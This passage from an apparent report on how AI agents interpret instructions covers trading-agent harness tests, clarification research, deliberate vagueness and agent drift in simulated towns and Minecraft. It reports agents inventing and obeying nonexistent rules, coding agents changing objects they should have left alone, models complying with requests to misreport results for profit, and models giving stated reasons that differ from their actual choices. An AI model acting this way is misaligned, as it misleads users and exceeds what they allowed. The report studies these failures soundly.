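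| Maximum trade size (5 to 100 percent of available ETH) and the tolerated price difference (0.10 to 50 percent) | In software outside the model | The software rejected the trade |
| Pausing, withdrawing and emergency selling | In controls outside the model | The user's action still took effect |

The trade-size slider and the maximum trade size have similar names, but the slider only suggested to the model how much to spend, while the maximum capped it. To guarantee that no trade spent more than a tenth of their available ETH, a user had to set the maximum. A strategy such as "Never buy DOGPANTS" was only text in the prompt, even at high priority, because the checks that Barton and colleagues list don't compare trades with written strategies.

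The platform ranked high-priority strategies below the hard limits and above the sliders, but the prompt was less clear about how restrictions should work. Under one passage in the condensed version that Barton and colleagues print, the model should hold off trading if a high-priority restriction is active and the agent complies with it. Read literally, that passage would make "avoid new tokens" stop all trading. Under another passage, the model should check each trade against the restrictions, which assumes that trading continues. Even after weeks of testing, the prompt left the model to reconcile the two.

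### What the pre-launch tests changed

The developers revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. To compare versions, they replayed 3,000 saved situations with the same market data, holdings, strategies and sliders, and took 60 samples at each slider level. They also ran groups of about 2,000 agents through many consecutive rounds, since some failures appear only when an agent reads its own earlier decisions. To find out why agents traded or held off, they had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 samples of the reasoning the trading model wrote before acting.

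One sentence in the prompt said that every trade costs 2.3 percent in fees. The model cited it in 3 percent of the reasoning samples when it was in paragraph 8, and in 74 percent after the developers moved it to paragraph 1 and changed nothing else. Barton and colleagues conclude that the model gave too much weight to what it read first, which fits Laddha and colleagues' finding that models tend to follow the earlier of two instructions in a single message.

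Agents that read about the fee before anything else often declined to trade because of it. Buying and later selling a token costs about 4.5 percent, which looks like a good reason not to trade unless the agent also knows that these tokens typically moved by 10 to 50 percent a day. At the peak, fees were the main reason for 32.5 percent of decisions to hold off. The share fell below 10 percent after the developers put the fee next to the typical price movements. This revision both moved the fee and gave the model something to compare it with, so the test doesn't show which change helped more.

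In another version, 57 percent of sell decisions cited rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". The prompt contained a lot of law-like wording, which makes answers in the same style more likely. It also listed the agent's recent decisions, so an invented rule could reappear in the next prompt and look like a precedent. An agent could then keep paying fees to obey a rule that neither its user nor its developers had written.

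The developers removed the law-like wording, added that earlier decisions were context and not precedent, and told the model not to invent rules or thresholds. The share of decisions that mentioned an invented rule fell to 3 percent. However, because the new instructions forbade inventing rules, some agents may have kept selling for the same poor reasons without calling them rules.

The list of recent decisions also led some agents to cite the number of rounds since their last trade as a reason to trade. The five-minute interval between rounds was only the harness's schedule for calling the model. The developers told the model not to trade at fixed intervals and filtered repeated entries out of the list. Barton and colleagues report that the behavior became less common but give no figure.

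The same tests produced the inverted activity setting. Barton and colleagues attribute the inversion to the model treating minimum rates for holding off as targets. A model that makes one choice per call also can't easily follow a rate, because it can't hold off for part of a call. Under the replacement wording, the model had to judge whether the market offered a fresh advantage, which it could do from the data it was given. The explanation is still incomplete, because if the most active level had the lowest minimum, as its purpose implies, agents aiming for that minimum should still have traded the most.

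The largest improvement came from explaining a payout to the agents. The platform periodically eliminated the token with the lowest total value and compensated its holders. In one test, the price of DOGPANTS crashed during its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although keeping the token could have paid more. The prompt had described the crash before it mentioned the compensation, and a crash is normally a sign that buying the token was a mistake.

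The developers rewrote the passage to put the payout first, in wording close to the platform's published rules, and left the agents to decide whether to hold or sell. Agents in the affected test group became much more willing to hold tokens, and the share of ETH they had invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 percent. Barton and colleagues don't report how many agents sold during a later elimination, which would have tested more directly whether the model had understood the payout.

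### Does reliability come from the harness?

Barton and colleagues conclude that reliability came from the system around the model, not from the model alone. The replayed situations support part of this claim. Moving one sentence in the prompt changed what the agents reasoned about while the model and market data stayed the same, so the prompt must have caused the change.

A separate internal test compared models and harnesses directly, but its results are harder to interpret. Models had to construct a correct token swap. Claude 4 succeeded 87 percent of the time in May 2025, Claude 4.6 reached 96 percent in March 2026, and adding a harness like DX Terminal Pro's raised this to 99.9 percent. The newer model thus cut failures from 13 to 4 percent, and the harness cut them further to 0.1 percent. No result is given for the older model with the improved harness. If that combination had also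 reached 99.9 percent, the harness would have made the better model unnecessary for this task, whereas a result near 90 percent would have meant that the harness depended on a good model.

The live platform also reached 99.9 percent, but on a different measure, the share of submitted trades that settled on the blockchain. This measure excludes replies that the harness rejected, so a stricter harness could raise the figure without improving the model's replies. It also counts a settled trade as a success even if the user would not have wanted it.

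The live event used only one model, so it can't show what a different model would have done. The developers had chosen Qwen3-235B after comparing several models on 250 trading situations, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, which suggests that they expected the choice to matter. They also had a stake in how much the model mattered, because their company ran the product and had built the harness, while the model came from someone else.

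Much of the evidence about agents' motives comes from Claude's labels. Barton and colleagues checked these against measures such as how often agents traded, but they report no comparison with human labels. Even accurate labels would describe only the reasons the model gave. In another test, the same group rotated the names of tokens over real market data. Models picked tokens more often when they had animal names, but cited market data as the reason.

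Agents that use a keyboard and mouse are evidence against a general version of the claim. Gemini Pro scored 7 percent on SIMA 2's tasks even after considerable work on prompts, and the improvement came from training on gameplay. Stronger models may also need less support. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argues that models will take over the work of harnesses and that the race to build them will matter for only about 12 months. The Minecraft run partly fits this view, since the Gemini agents had no game-specific tools from human developers.

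Kilpatrick's prediction is plausible for the parts of a harness that compensate for a model's weaknesses. A better model might give the fee its proper weight wherever the sentence about it appears. But the maximum trade size would stop being a hard limit if the model took over enforcing it.

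## What instructions leave unsaid

A harness can deliver every word of an instruction to the model, and the agent can still do something its user never wanted, because the words allowed it. Four different faults have this effect. They look alike from outside, since the user sees only an unwelcome entry in the log, but they need different repairs. Here is one of each from the simulated town:

| Fault | Example | Why it goes wrong | Repair |
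|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Sell your neighbour the table and the cart for 10 coins" | The sentence has two meanings, 10 coins for both or 10 coins each | Choose one meaning |
| Vagueness | "Don't buy expensive bread" | "Expensive" has no sharp border. Bread is cheap at 3 coins and expensive at 30, but at 6 it could be either | Set a limit |
| Underspecification | "Bring home two loaves tonight" | Buying the loaves and taking them from a neighbour's kitchen would both comply | Rule out the unacceptable ways |
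| Clear instruction that doesn't serve the aim | "Spend nothing on food until you can afford the house" | The agent obeys, falls ill and loses its wages | Give a different instruction |

A clarifying question can resolve ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification. It helps little when an instruction is clear but unwise, because the user would confirm that they meant what they typed. The agent in the last example could still warn that hunger will delay the house, because the user included that goal in the instruction. If the user had typed only "spend nothing on food", the agent would have had no basis for the warning.

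Ambiguity is usually visible in the sentence itself, whereas underspecification also depends on the environment. If a simulated town's software doesn't let agents take each other's goods, "bring home two loaves tonight" leaves out nothing important. If the developer later makes theft possible, the same instruction becomes underspecified because it leaves out whether the agent may steal the loaves.

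Researchers define ambiguity and underspecification differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a request ambiguous when several readings would each lead to a complete result, and underspecified when it lacks a fact the agent needs to succeed. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "task underspecification" for both. Two experiments on "underspecified" tasks may therefore measure different faults.

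### "Walk forward"

AI Says, a computer game from the Swedish developer Duck Milk Studios, is a puzzle game about incomplete instructions. According to Bannier's *‘AI Says’ choose your words carefully*, the player guides a test subject past spikes, drops and hydraulic hammers using only typed or spoken words. The player can see the hazards, but the AI that controls the character can't. If the player types "walk forward" without saying where to stop, the character may walk off the edge of a platform.

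The studio's chief executive, David Marquardt, told Bannier, "Ambiguity is the challenge." In the terms used above, "walk forward" is underspecified rather than ambiguous, because its meaning is clear but an agent could comply by stopping after two steps or by walking off the edge.

Whether the agent erred depends on what it could have known. It couldn't see the edge, so it had no reason to prefer two steps to ten. Walking on after seeing the edge would have been an error, because almost no player wants the character to fall. One could still object that an agent in a chamber full of traps should treat a command with no stopping point as incomplete, even if it can't see the traps. It could take one step and wait, or ask how far to go.

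That caution can lower a player's grade, because the game rewards using fewer prompts. A player who wanted the agent to walk to the far wall would score badly if it stopped after every step. The player and the developer both contributed to the fall. The player left out a fact that only the player knew, and the developer chose what the agent does when a command gives no stopping point. The agent made no mistake that it could have detected from the command and its surroundings, except perhaps not asking where to stop.

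Adding more detail only partly helps. Players can try to finish a whole chamber with a single prompt, but Bannier points out that each extra direction is another one the AI could misread. If an agent carried out each direction correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time.

Marquardt describes the technology as a specialised in-game AI rather than a ChatGPT integration, so the game illustrates the problem but doesn't show how well large language models handle it.

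### Literal obedience and inferred intent

A literal agent does only what the words name, so users can learn how it works. A player who loses a test subject by telling it to "walk forward" knows to add a distance next time. Literal obedience also helps users with unusual aims. A user who tells the baker to give away 20 loaves may want to build goodwill, and an agent that assumed the instruction was a mistake would get in the way.

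Agents that follow instructions literally typically cause harm by doing something the user forgot to forbid. Huang and colleagues tested agents on 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a sales report. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0 percent of runs. When the researchers removed the restrictions from the instructions, agents finished 77.5 percent, but none of those runs counted as a success because each broke a restriction that the user was assumed to have in mind.

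This result partly reflects the design of the tasks. The researchers gave the agents tools that could access protected information, then graded the agents against rules they had not received. The agents were much like the character in AI Says, walking towards an edge it couldn't see. A careful person would guess some of the missing rules, such as not opening a file of passwords, but might well break others.

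An agent that infers intent acts on what the user probably wanted. The best argument for this approach is that no user can list every requirement. Without it, "Bring home two loaves" would need clauses about theft, borrowing and stale bread, and the list would still have gaps. Inference also lets people speak normally, as one user did when sending SIMA 2 to the tomato-coloured house.

Inference typically fails when an agent acts on a plausible guess as if it were the instruction. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 kinds of maintenance work on software systems, such as deleting old branches of code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction and kept the environment and the correct action the same. Among runs in which the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 percent of the time when the instruction named the exact object.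 When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", the agent did so only 8.6 percent of the time, and 75.1 percent of the time it changed something it should have left alone. In the logs, agents picked a likely object from the context and went ahead.

Agents handled unclear intent better than an unclear target. The share of safe successes fell from 50.9 to 29.4 percent as instructions became vaguer about what the user wanted done. Ji and colleagues conclude that an agent can often work out the action if it knows which object the user means. If a user has time to add only one detail, naming the object is therefore usually the best choice.

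### Asking or guessing

An agent that can reach its user has a third option, which is to ask. Whether it should ask depends on how much trouble a question would cause and how much harm a mistake would likely do.

Suppose the town agent reads "Sell your neighbour the table and the cart for 10 coins." It estimates a 70 percent chance that the user means 10 coins for both and a 30 percent chance that the user means 10 coins each. A wrong guess counts as a loss of 10 coins, because either the user receives 10 too few or the neighbour, whom the user wanted to treat fairly, pays 10 too many. Interrupting the user counts as a loss of 2 coins, for the time and annoyance.

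If the agent guesses, it should choose the likelier reading. It will then be wrong 30 percent of the time, for an average cost of 0.3 × 10 = 3. Asking costs 2 and removes the risk, so asking is better by 1 coin on average. In general, if *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

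The answer flips when any one of these numbers moves far enough while the others stay the same:

- Guessing is better if the agent is more than 80 percent sure of the likelier reading.
- It is also better if a wrong guess costs less than about 6.7 coins.
- It is better, too, if a question costs more than 3 coins, for example because the user is asleep and the neighbour will buy another table in the meantime.

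The calculation assumes that the user replies and that the reply resolves the agent's question. If only half of the agent's questions get a useful answer, the expected loss from asking is 2 plus half of the original risk, or 3.5 in total, and guessing is better again. With these figures, asking is better only if the chance of a useful answer is above two-thirds.

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an agent around the general form of this rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out after each answer, averages over the answers, and subtracts its estimate for the best action without asking. It asks only if the difference outweighs the burden of the question. The agent matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping.

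The rule for when to ask uses probabilities from the language model, so it can't correct the model's overconfidence. If the model assigns a 90 percent probability to a reading that is right only 70 percent of the time, the agent will put the expected loss at 1 coin and guess when it should have asked.

It can, however, rule out pointless questions. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. If the neighbour has only 10 coins and the user would accept a sale at either price, the agent has no reason to ask which price the user meant.

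Sometimes the user can correct a wrong guess afterwards. If the user would notice the sale and could reverse it at a total cost of 4 coins, guessing would cost 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 coins on average, less than asking a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) included such corrections in its agent's calculation. In a question-answering task where a simulated user could correct the answer, the agent often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In a household-planning task, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked.

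Easy corrections are less common when agents run unattended. A user who checks in once a month can't reverse the sale of a cart if the neighbour who bought it has since sold it to someone else.

### Whether agents notice and ask

Most agents have no explicit rule for when to ask for clarification. To see what they do without one, researchers remove information from fully specified tasks and check whether the agent asks for it. Another model often plays the user and supplies the missing facts on request.

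In an early experiment of this kind, *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model shorten 500 descriptions of software faults so that important details were missing. Agents almost never asked about the missing details unless the prompt told them to. When required to ask, they fixed up to 74 percent more faults than they had without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 performed 89 percent as well as it did with complete descriptions, while Llama 3.1, an older open model, performed 54 percent as well. Most of the models also had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, so telling them to ask when something was missing would not have been enough.

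Pu and colleagues gave newer models an optional tool for putting questions to a simulated user. On one set of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on every complete task. On the incomplete versions, it did so for 47 percent without the tool and 78 percent with it, so asking recovered a little under three-fifths of the loss. The size of the loss is less informative, because the researchers selected tasks that the models could do when complete, and agents had always failed half of the incomplete versions in trials.

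The same study found large differences in how readily models asked questions. On those 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97 percent of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 percent. On a set of coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of attempts and raised its success rate from 69 to 91 percent. But GPT-5.2 asked many unnecessary questions, and on two of the three task sets its gain per question was the lowest or close to the lowest.

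One sentence about the user changed how often the agent asked questions. Across 300 attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a user waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. When it asked fewer questions, the agent also recovered less of its lost performance. The user can therefore state in plain language how much an interruption should count in the calculation above.

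Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than omitting the detail, because the agent may confidently assume the wrong thing, whereas an obvious gap may prompt it to ask. Huang and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. In their tests of five models in four harnesses, success fell from 76.5 percent with complete instructions to 25.0 percent when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5 percent when it was missing.

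Much of the disagreement comes from how Huang and colleagues scored runs in which the agent asked a question. Nobody answered the agents, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average on the complete task. Success with a missing goal rose to 36.6 percent, above the 31.6 percent for an ambiguous one. The estimate is probably generous, since it assumes that a single question would have supplied all the missing information.

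For missing restrictions, success rose only from 0 to 3.2 percent. Agents seldom ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists. Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not steadily more often as the user's intent became vaguer. If three branches of code could be "the old one", the agent can list them and ask which to delete, but a vague wish gives it no options to list. The user should state prohibitions at the start, because the agent is unlikely to ask about them.

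The stakes also made little difference to how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0 percent when it would have spread through a shared or live system. Under the expected-cost rule, agents should ask more questions or show more restraint when the possible loss is larger. Ji and colleagues had switched off confirmation for individual actions, which may have encouraged the agents to act, but people who leave agents running unattended often switch it off too.

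The harness also affects how often an agent asks the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini did so in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5 percent in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking an obvious option by providing a tool for it. On DX Terminal Pro, the three calls agents were permitted to make did not include asking the user a question.

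*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes models' reluctance to ask questions mainly to training, which teaches them to answer questions but doesn't teach them to judge when they need to ask one. Prompts alone may not fix this. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) guards against vague questions by hiding three to five facts in each task and revealing one only when a question targets it directly.

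Training specifically for clarification gives better results. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6 percent of incomplete instructions. Across both complete and incomplete instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed in 83.95 percent of cases, which is a more useful measure because an agent could beat the first figure by always asking. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small trained model matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Beyond a certain point, further questions often did not improve results and sometimes made them worse.

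### Deliberate vagueness

All these experiments assume that the user wants to be understood. Some users would rather leave part of an instruction unsaid, because saying it would mean openly asking for something dishonest.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls and earned 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a reported 2, and so on up to 6 cents, whatever the die had actually shown. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a machine in one of three ways:

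- With rules, participants specified which number the machine should report for each of the six possible rolls.
- With examples, they chose one of three sets of past reports for the machine to learn from. One was honest, one contained some cheating, and one reported a 6 every time.
- With a goal, they set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95 percent of people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reporting, the share fell to about 75 percent with rules, 50 percent with examples and 15 percent with the goal dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures were almost the same among the roughly half who did.

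Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of cheating openly. Someone who writes rules has to enter "report 6" beside a roll of 1, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This explanation fits the order of the results but is incomplete, since the researchers had not expected honesty to fall when participants wrote explicit rules.

The dial's format may also explain part of the drop. Only the "maximize accuracy" end counted as honest, so a person choosing one of the seven positions at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time, close to the observed share. Some participants may have chosen a middle position without thinking of it as cheating. The results with examples are harder to explain this way, because one of the three options was plainly honest and only about half of participants chose it.

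The machines in these two studies were simple algorithms. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial. About 25 percent classified their own instructions as asking for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Plain language therefore seems to encourage cheating less than a dial labelled "profit" does. However, independent readers classified 40 percent of the instructions as requests for cheating. Some writers may have hinted at more than they admitted, or the readers may have seen hints that weren't there.

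A user who is vague on purpose probably wouldn't want an agent that asks for clarification. A question like "Should I report a 6 when you rolled a 1?" forces the user to make the choice that the dial let them avoid. Köbis and colleagues didn't test agents that ask, but the question could discourage cheating for the same reason that people cheated less with rules than with the dial.

When people who wanted full cheating wrote the instructions for a task of reporting die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. These models are older, and newer ones may refuse more often. Human agents were paid to comply but carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of such requests in this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax. The most effective warning tested was a sentence at the end of the user's prompt that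 forbade misreporting die rolls under any circumstances. A general reminder about fairness was less effective, so whoever adds the warning has to foresee the specific form of cheating.

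## How agents adapt when the environment changes

An instruction can cover everything important when the user writes it but be incomplete three weeks later. This happened with "save money for a house" when the price of bread doubled in the simulated town. If the agent's behavior then changes, the user needs a way to tell whether it is adapting to the new conditions or drifting away from what the user wanted.

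### A test for adaptation and drift

A change in an agent's behaviour is adaptation if the user, after learning about the new conditions, would endorse the new behaviour as a way of carrying out the instruction. Otherwise, the change is drift.

The user has to know the conditions, because an agent that starts skipping meals may seem to be behaving badly to someone who doesn't know the price of bread. The user also has to endorse the behaviour as serving the instruction, because people often like things they didn't ask for. If the agent spends 50 coins on a fiddle and the user is delighted, the user has changed their mind about the house, but the purchase was still drift. Finally, the user has to judge the behaviour without knowing how it turned out. Spending all 140 coins on bread to resell looks clever if the price doubles again and foolish if it falls, although the agent made the same choice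 on the same information.

The test is harder to apply when a goal becomes impossible. Suppose the town stops selling houses. An agent that keeps skipping meals to save for one hasn't drifted, because its behavior hasn't changed, but the saving is now pointless. Almost any user would endorse stopping and reporting the problem. Renting a room instead would pass the test if the user wanted the agent to have somewhere to live, but fail if the user wanted something to sell later. To replace an impossible goal with a similar one, the agent needs to know why the user wanted a house, and a five-word instruction doesn't include the reason.

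Agents also misjudge what is possible. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a contest in Bed Wars, a team combat mode, between ten agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and ten running on Claude Opus 5.5. A bug in a tool stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the bug and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. Üren's *Bin yapay zeka kendi köyünü kurdu* (2025) reports that in Project Sid, a Minecraft experiment with about a thousand agents, some groups kept pursuing goals they couldn't reach, and the developers had to add mechanisms to break these loops.

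Pursuing a goal can also become harmful. If the agent can save only by starving until it is too ill to work, the user would almost certainly want it to eat, so eating is adaptation even though it delays the house. The test's result is less comfortable when the harm falls on others. If the agent can stay on schedule by buying all the bread before its neighbours wake and reselling it to them at triple the price, a user who cares only about the house would endorse this, so it counts as adaptation.

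The test therefore measures how faithful the agent is to its user. The developer, the platform and the people affected may separately ask whether the behaviour is acceptable. An agent that tells its user it won't profiteer has departed from the instruction, perhaps rightly. But the user knows this at once, whereas drift can go unnoticed for weeks.

Researchers cannot ask the user after every change whether they endorse what the agent did, so they use a substitute that is easier to measure, such as an answer the designers wrote beforehand, the same agent's behaviour under calm conditions, or their own judgement. These substitutes are guesses, of varying quality, about what a user would endorse.

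### From noticing a change to making a new plan

An agent can't respond to a change unless its prompt shows some sign of it. Some changes are easy to notice because an action fails, such as trying to buy bread when the bakery has sold out, or because the harness reports an event, such as a new message. The doubled price of bread was harder to notice because every purchase still succeeded, although slower than expected growth in savings would have been a clue.

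Once an agent notices a change, the response that takes the least effort is *local repair*, which alters the next step or two and leaves the rest of the plan alone. For example, if the bakery has no bread, the agent buys fish instead. In AIvilization, when an agent's action fails, it first consults a short-term record of what has and hasn't worked recently. Fan and colleagues compare this to muscle memory.

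Changes to a plan that each make sense on their own can add up to a bad plan. Suppose the bakery runs out of bread every evening and the agent buys a cake for 9 coins instead. Each cake is a reasonable way to avoid hunger. But the agent earns 10 coins a day, so it now saves only 1, and it would take 260 days to save the 260 coins it still needs.

The agent can catch such problems by checking its plan in a *predictive model* before acting. This software applies the planned actions in order, starting from the agent's current state, to find where the plan would fail. Suppose the town agent plans to eat every other day so that it can keep saving 7 coins a day. It starts with 100 points of health, loses 5 for each missed meal and can't work if its health is below 40. The thirteenth missed meal, around day 26, would lower its health to 35. The agent would then stop earning, with only 182 of the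 260 coins saved.

AIvilization's action simulator does this kind of projection, looking for missing resources, broken constraints and steps that contradict one another. When it finds a fault, the system first tries ready-made fixes. If they don't work, a correction module uses past experience to suggest another action or a small change to the plan. None of this requires the full planner.

A predictive model can also make a plan look better than it is. If the town's simulator still used the old bread price of 3 coins, it would predict that an agent eating daily could save the missing money in 38 days, but it would take 65 days at the real price. A simulator that checks only whether actions are possible would also allow the nightly cake, because the agent can afford it.

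*Full replanning* discards the current plan and starts again from the goal. In AIvilization, several failed repairs in a row or a major change in circumstances can trigger it, although Fan and colleagues don't say how large the change must be. The planner divides the goal into branches again and ranks the sub-tasks in each based on the agent's state and current prices. A smaller planner then turns the chosen sub-task into actions. The last step merges actions from different branches based on their urgency, their contribution to the goal, and the time and energy available. This should stop the agent from ruining its health to produce more goods, for example.

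An agent can get stuck if it replans too rarely. AI Digest observed a group of agents, the AI Village, as they chose and played games. GPT-5.1 spent four days following the walls of the first level of the dungeon game *Hack*, looking for the stairs down. Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 switched quickly to games that suited them better when their first choice didn't work out. Replanning too often is also risky, because the agent interprets the user's goal again each time and could misread it. A harness can reduce this risk by keeping the user's words fixed and letting the agent replace only what it derived from them.

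### Testing AIvilization's planner

Fan and colleagues tested their planner by removing parts of it. One simplified version had a single branch, so the agent considered work, trade and study together. Another kept the parallel branches but had them list actions without first breaking the objective into sub-tasks. Each version controlled 80 agents, five for each of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. All agents began with no money, goods or education, and 60 points each of health, energy and satiety (how well fed an agent is). The researchers gave them one of four long-term goals in each test.

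| Goal and measure | Full planner | Single branch | No sub-tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make valuable goods, earn money and stay healthy: net worth | 110,098 | 75,237 | 95,279 |
| Same goal: high-tech items made | 8.33 | 7.85 | 7.85 |
| Same goal: education score | 20.9 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Earn money and study: net worth | 239,980 | 163,788 | 259,514 |
| Earn money and study: education score | 125.3 | 103.6 | 158.5 |
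| Try many different actions: number tried | 66.0 | 65.4 | 42.1 |
| Make chips efficiently: chips made | 6.14 | 6.15 | 5.60 |

The full planner did best on the goal with the most competing demands. Its agents ended with 16 percent more wealth than those of the next-best version. They also studied more, although the goal included no instruction to study. Fan and colleagues interpret the extra study as an investment in later efficiency. The agents' extra work left them with the lowest energy of the three groups, at 110 points against 166 and 183. They came second on satiety and health, but the paper's text and table differ on which simplified version came first on each.

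When the goal was to earn money and study, the version without sub-tasks scored 8 percent higher on wealth and 26 percent higher on education. Fan and colleagues explain that studying, unlike making a circuit board, has no complicated prerequisites, so breaking the objective down added overhead with little benefit. The version with a single branch was just as good at making chips. It also tried almost as many different actions as the full planner, though it needed more game time to do so. These results support AIvilization's use of a shorter route for commands, since an elaborate planner adds nothing when a user asks for something as simple as ten fish.

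Some of the gaps are too small to interpret, because Fan and colleagues report averages without saying how much individual agents varied. More seriously, the experiment didn't test adaptation to a changed environment. The researchers didn't double any prices or close any shops partway through, so the agents dealt only with ordinary market movements and their own failures. On the public platform, at least one major market was also very stable, with the price of fish staying between 304.4 and 304.8 during a week in September 2025. To find out whether the planner helps agents adapt, the researchers could raise the price of food halfway through a run for some groups and not for others.

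### Gaia2 and ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark Gaia2 does change the environment during a task. As Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) explains, the agent operates a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, contacts, shopping and files, all filled with the history of an invented owner. It has 101 tools for doing so. The software can schedule events that happen whatever the agent is doing, such as an email that arrives two minutes after the start. Three of the benchmark's categories are especially relevant to instructions in a changing world:

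- **Adaptability** tasks require a response to something new, such as updating an email after further information arrives.
- **Time** tasks require an action at the right moment, such as ordering a cab after a three-minute delay.
- **Ambiguity** tasks contain requests that conflict, such as two appointments for the same hour, and the agent has to seek clarification.

Depending on the task, either software checks whether the agent's result exactly matches the expected one, or another language model judges the agent's work. The designers' expected result replaces the user's verdict. That substitution is safer here than in a simulated town because the tasks are everyday errands that need no specialist knowledge, and people should in principle be able to score 100 percent.

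GPT-5, set to high reasoning, ranked first among the models tested in September 2025. Its overall score was 42 percent on 1,120 scenarios, according to the benchmark's own paper. The best models had nearly solved the categories for multi-step instructions and searching, but they struggled with ambiguity and adaptability and scored lowest in the time category. Skill at carrying out instructions in a static environment was therefore a poor predictor of performance in a changing one.

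Timing is especially hard for a language model because it has no clock. Unless the harness adds the time to the prompt, the model can't tell a three-minute wait from a three-second one. Hugging Face suggests that specialised tools could help. One example would be a timer that calls the model again at a set time. All the models ran in the same simple loop, so their low scores on time partly reflect that harness.

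Models have improved greatly since then. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar, game-like environments without telling it the rules. When the test was released in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every environment and that the leading models scored below 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Frontier models can therefore learn how an unfamiliar environment works by acting in it, but the gap of about 30 points between the two set-ups shows that their performance still depends heavily on the software around them.

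Discovering new rules is a large part of adapting to a changed environment. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent that can do this would also keep to a user's instruction, because the test has no user with wishes of their own.

### The colony that stayed indoors

In the Civ50 experiment, capable agents pursued a loosely worded goal in a dangerous environment. The start-up investor Y Combinator ran it with Olam Labs, which builds environments for groups of agents. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours in Minecraft to "Build a thriving civilization." They could message each other and share files.

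The agents cut down almost every tree near their starting point within 90 seconds. Then night fell, and Minecraft's monsters came out. A zombie caught an agent called Rafe, who had been mining coal, and a spider killed Vera, who was carrying fertiliser to the farm. Of the 34 deaths in the whole run, 22 happened on the first night. Dead agents returned to the game and lost only what they were carrying, and a brief line about each death went into a log file.

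On later nights the agents crowded into shelters and attempted fewer risky tasks. The colony treated an agent called Ada as its leader because Ada came first in the directory. After the third night, Ada told the others to stop optional building and distant scouting and to "Idle in lit closed shelters until assigned short productive tasks." The agents also spent much of their time on administration. Tom's Hardware reports that four of them took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat.

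The agents' retreat indoors looks like adaptation at first, but more like drift by the third night. After 22 deaths, most users would endorse a retreat while the agents worked out what had gone wrong. By the third night, the agents had repeatedly seen that they lost only their equipment when they died, and a user who knew this would probably have wanted them to start building again. Staying indoors may well have kept them safer, as there were only 12 deaths in the remaining two hours and forty minutes, but the user had asked for a thriving civilization.

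Hunger complicates this judgement. In the order, Ada gave a "hungry workforce" as the reason and didn't mention monsters. The colony was short of food, and Ada's notes advised against long journeys on an empty stomach. A user who knew this might have accepted a pause to grow wheat. Y Combinator attributes the caution to the deaths, but there was no comparison colony that had a quiet first night. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* points out that this was a single run with a single model.

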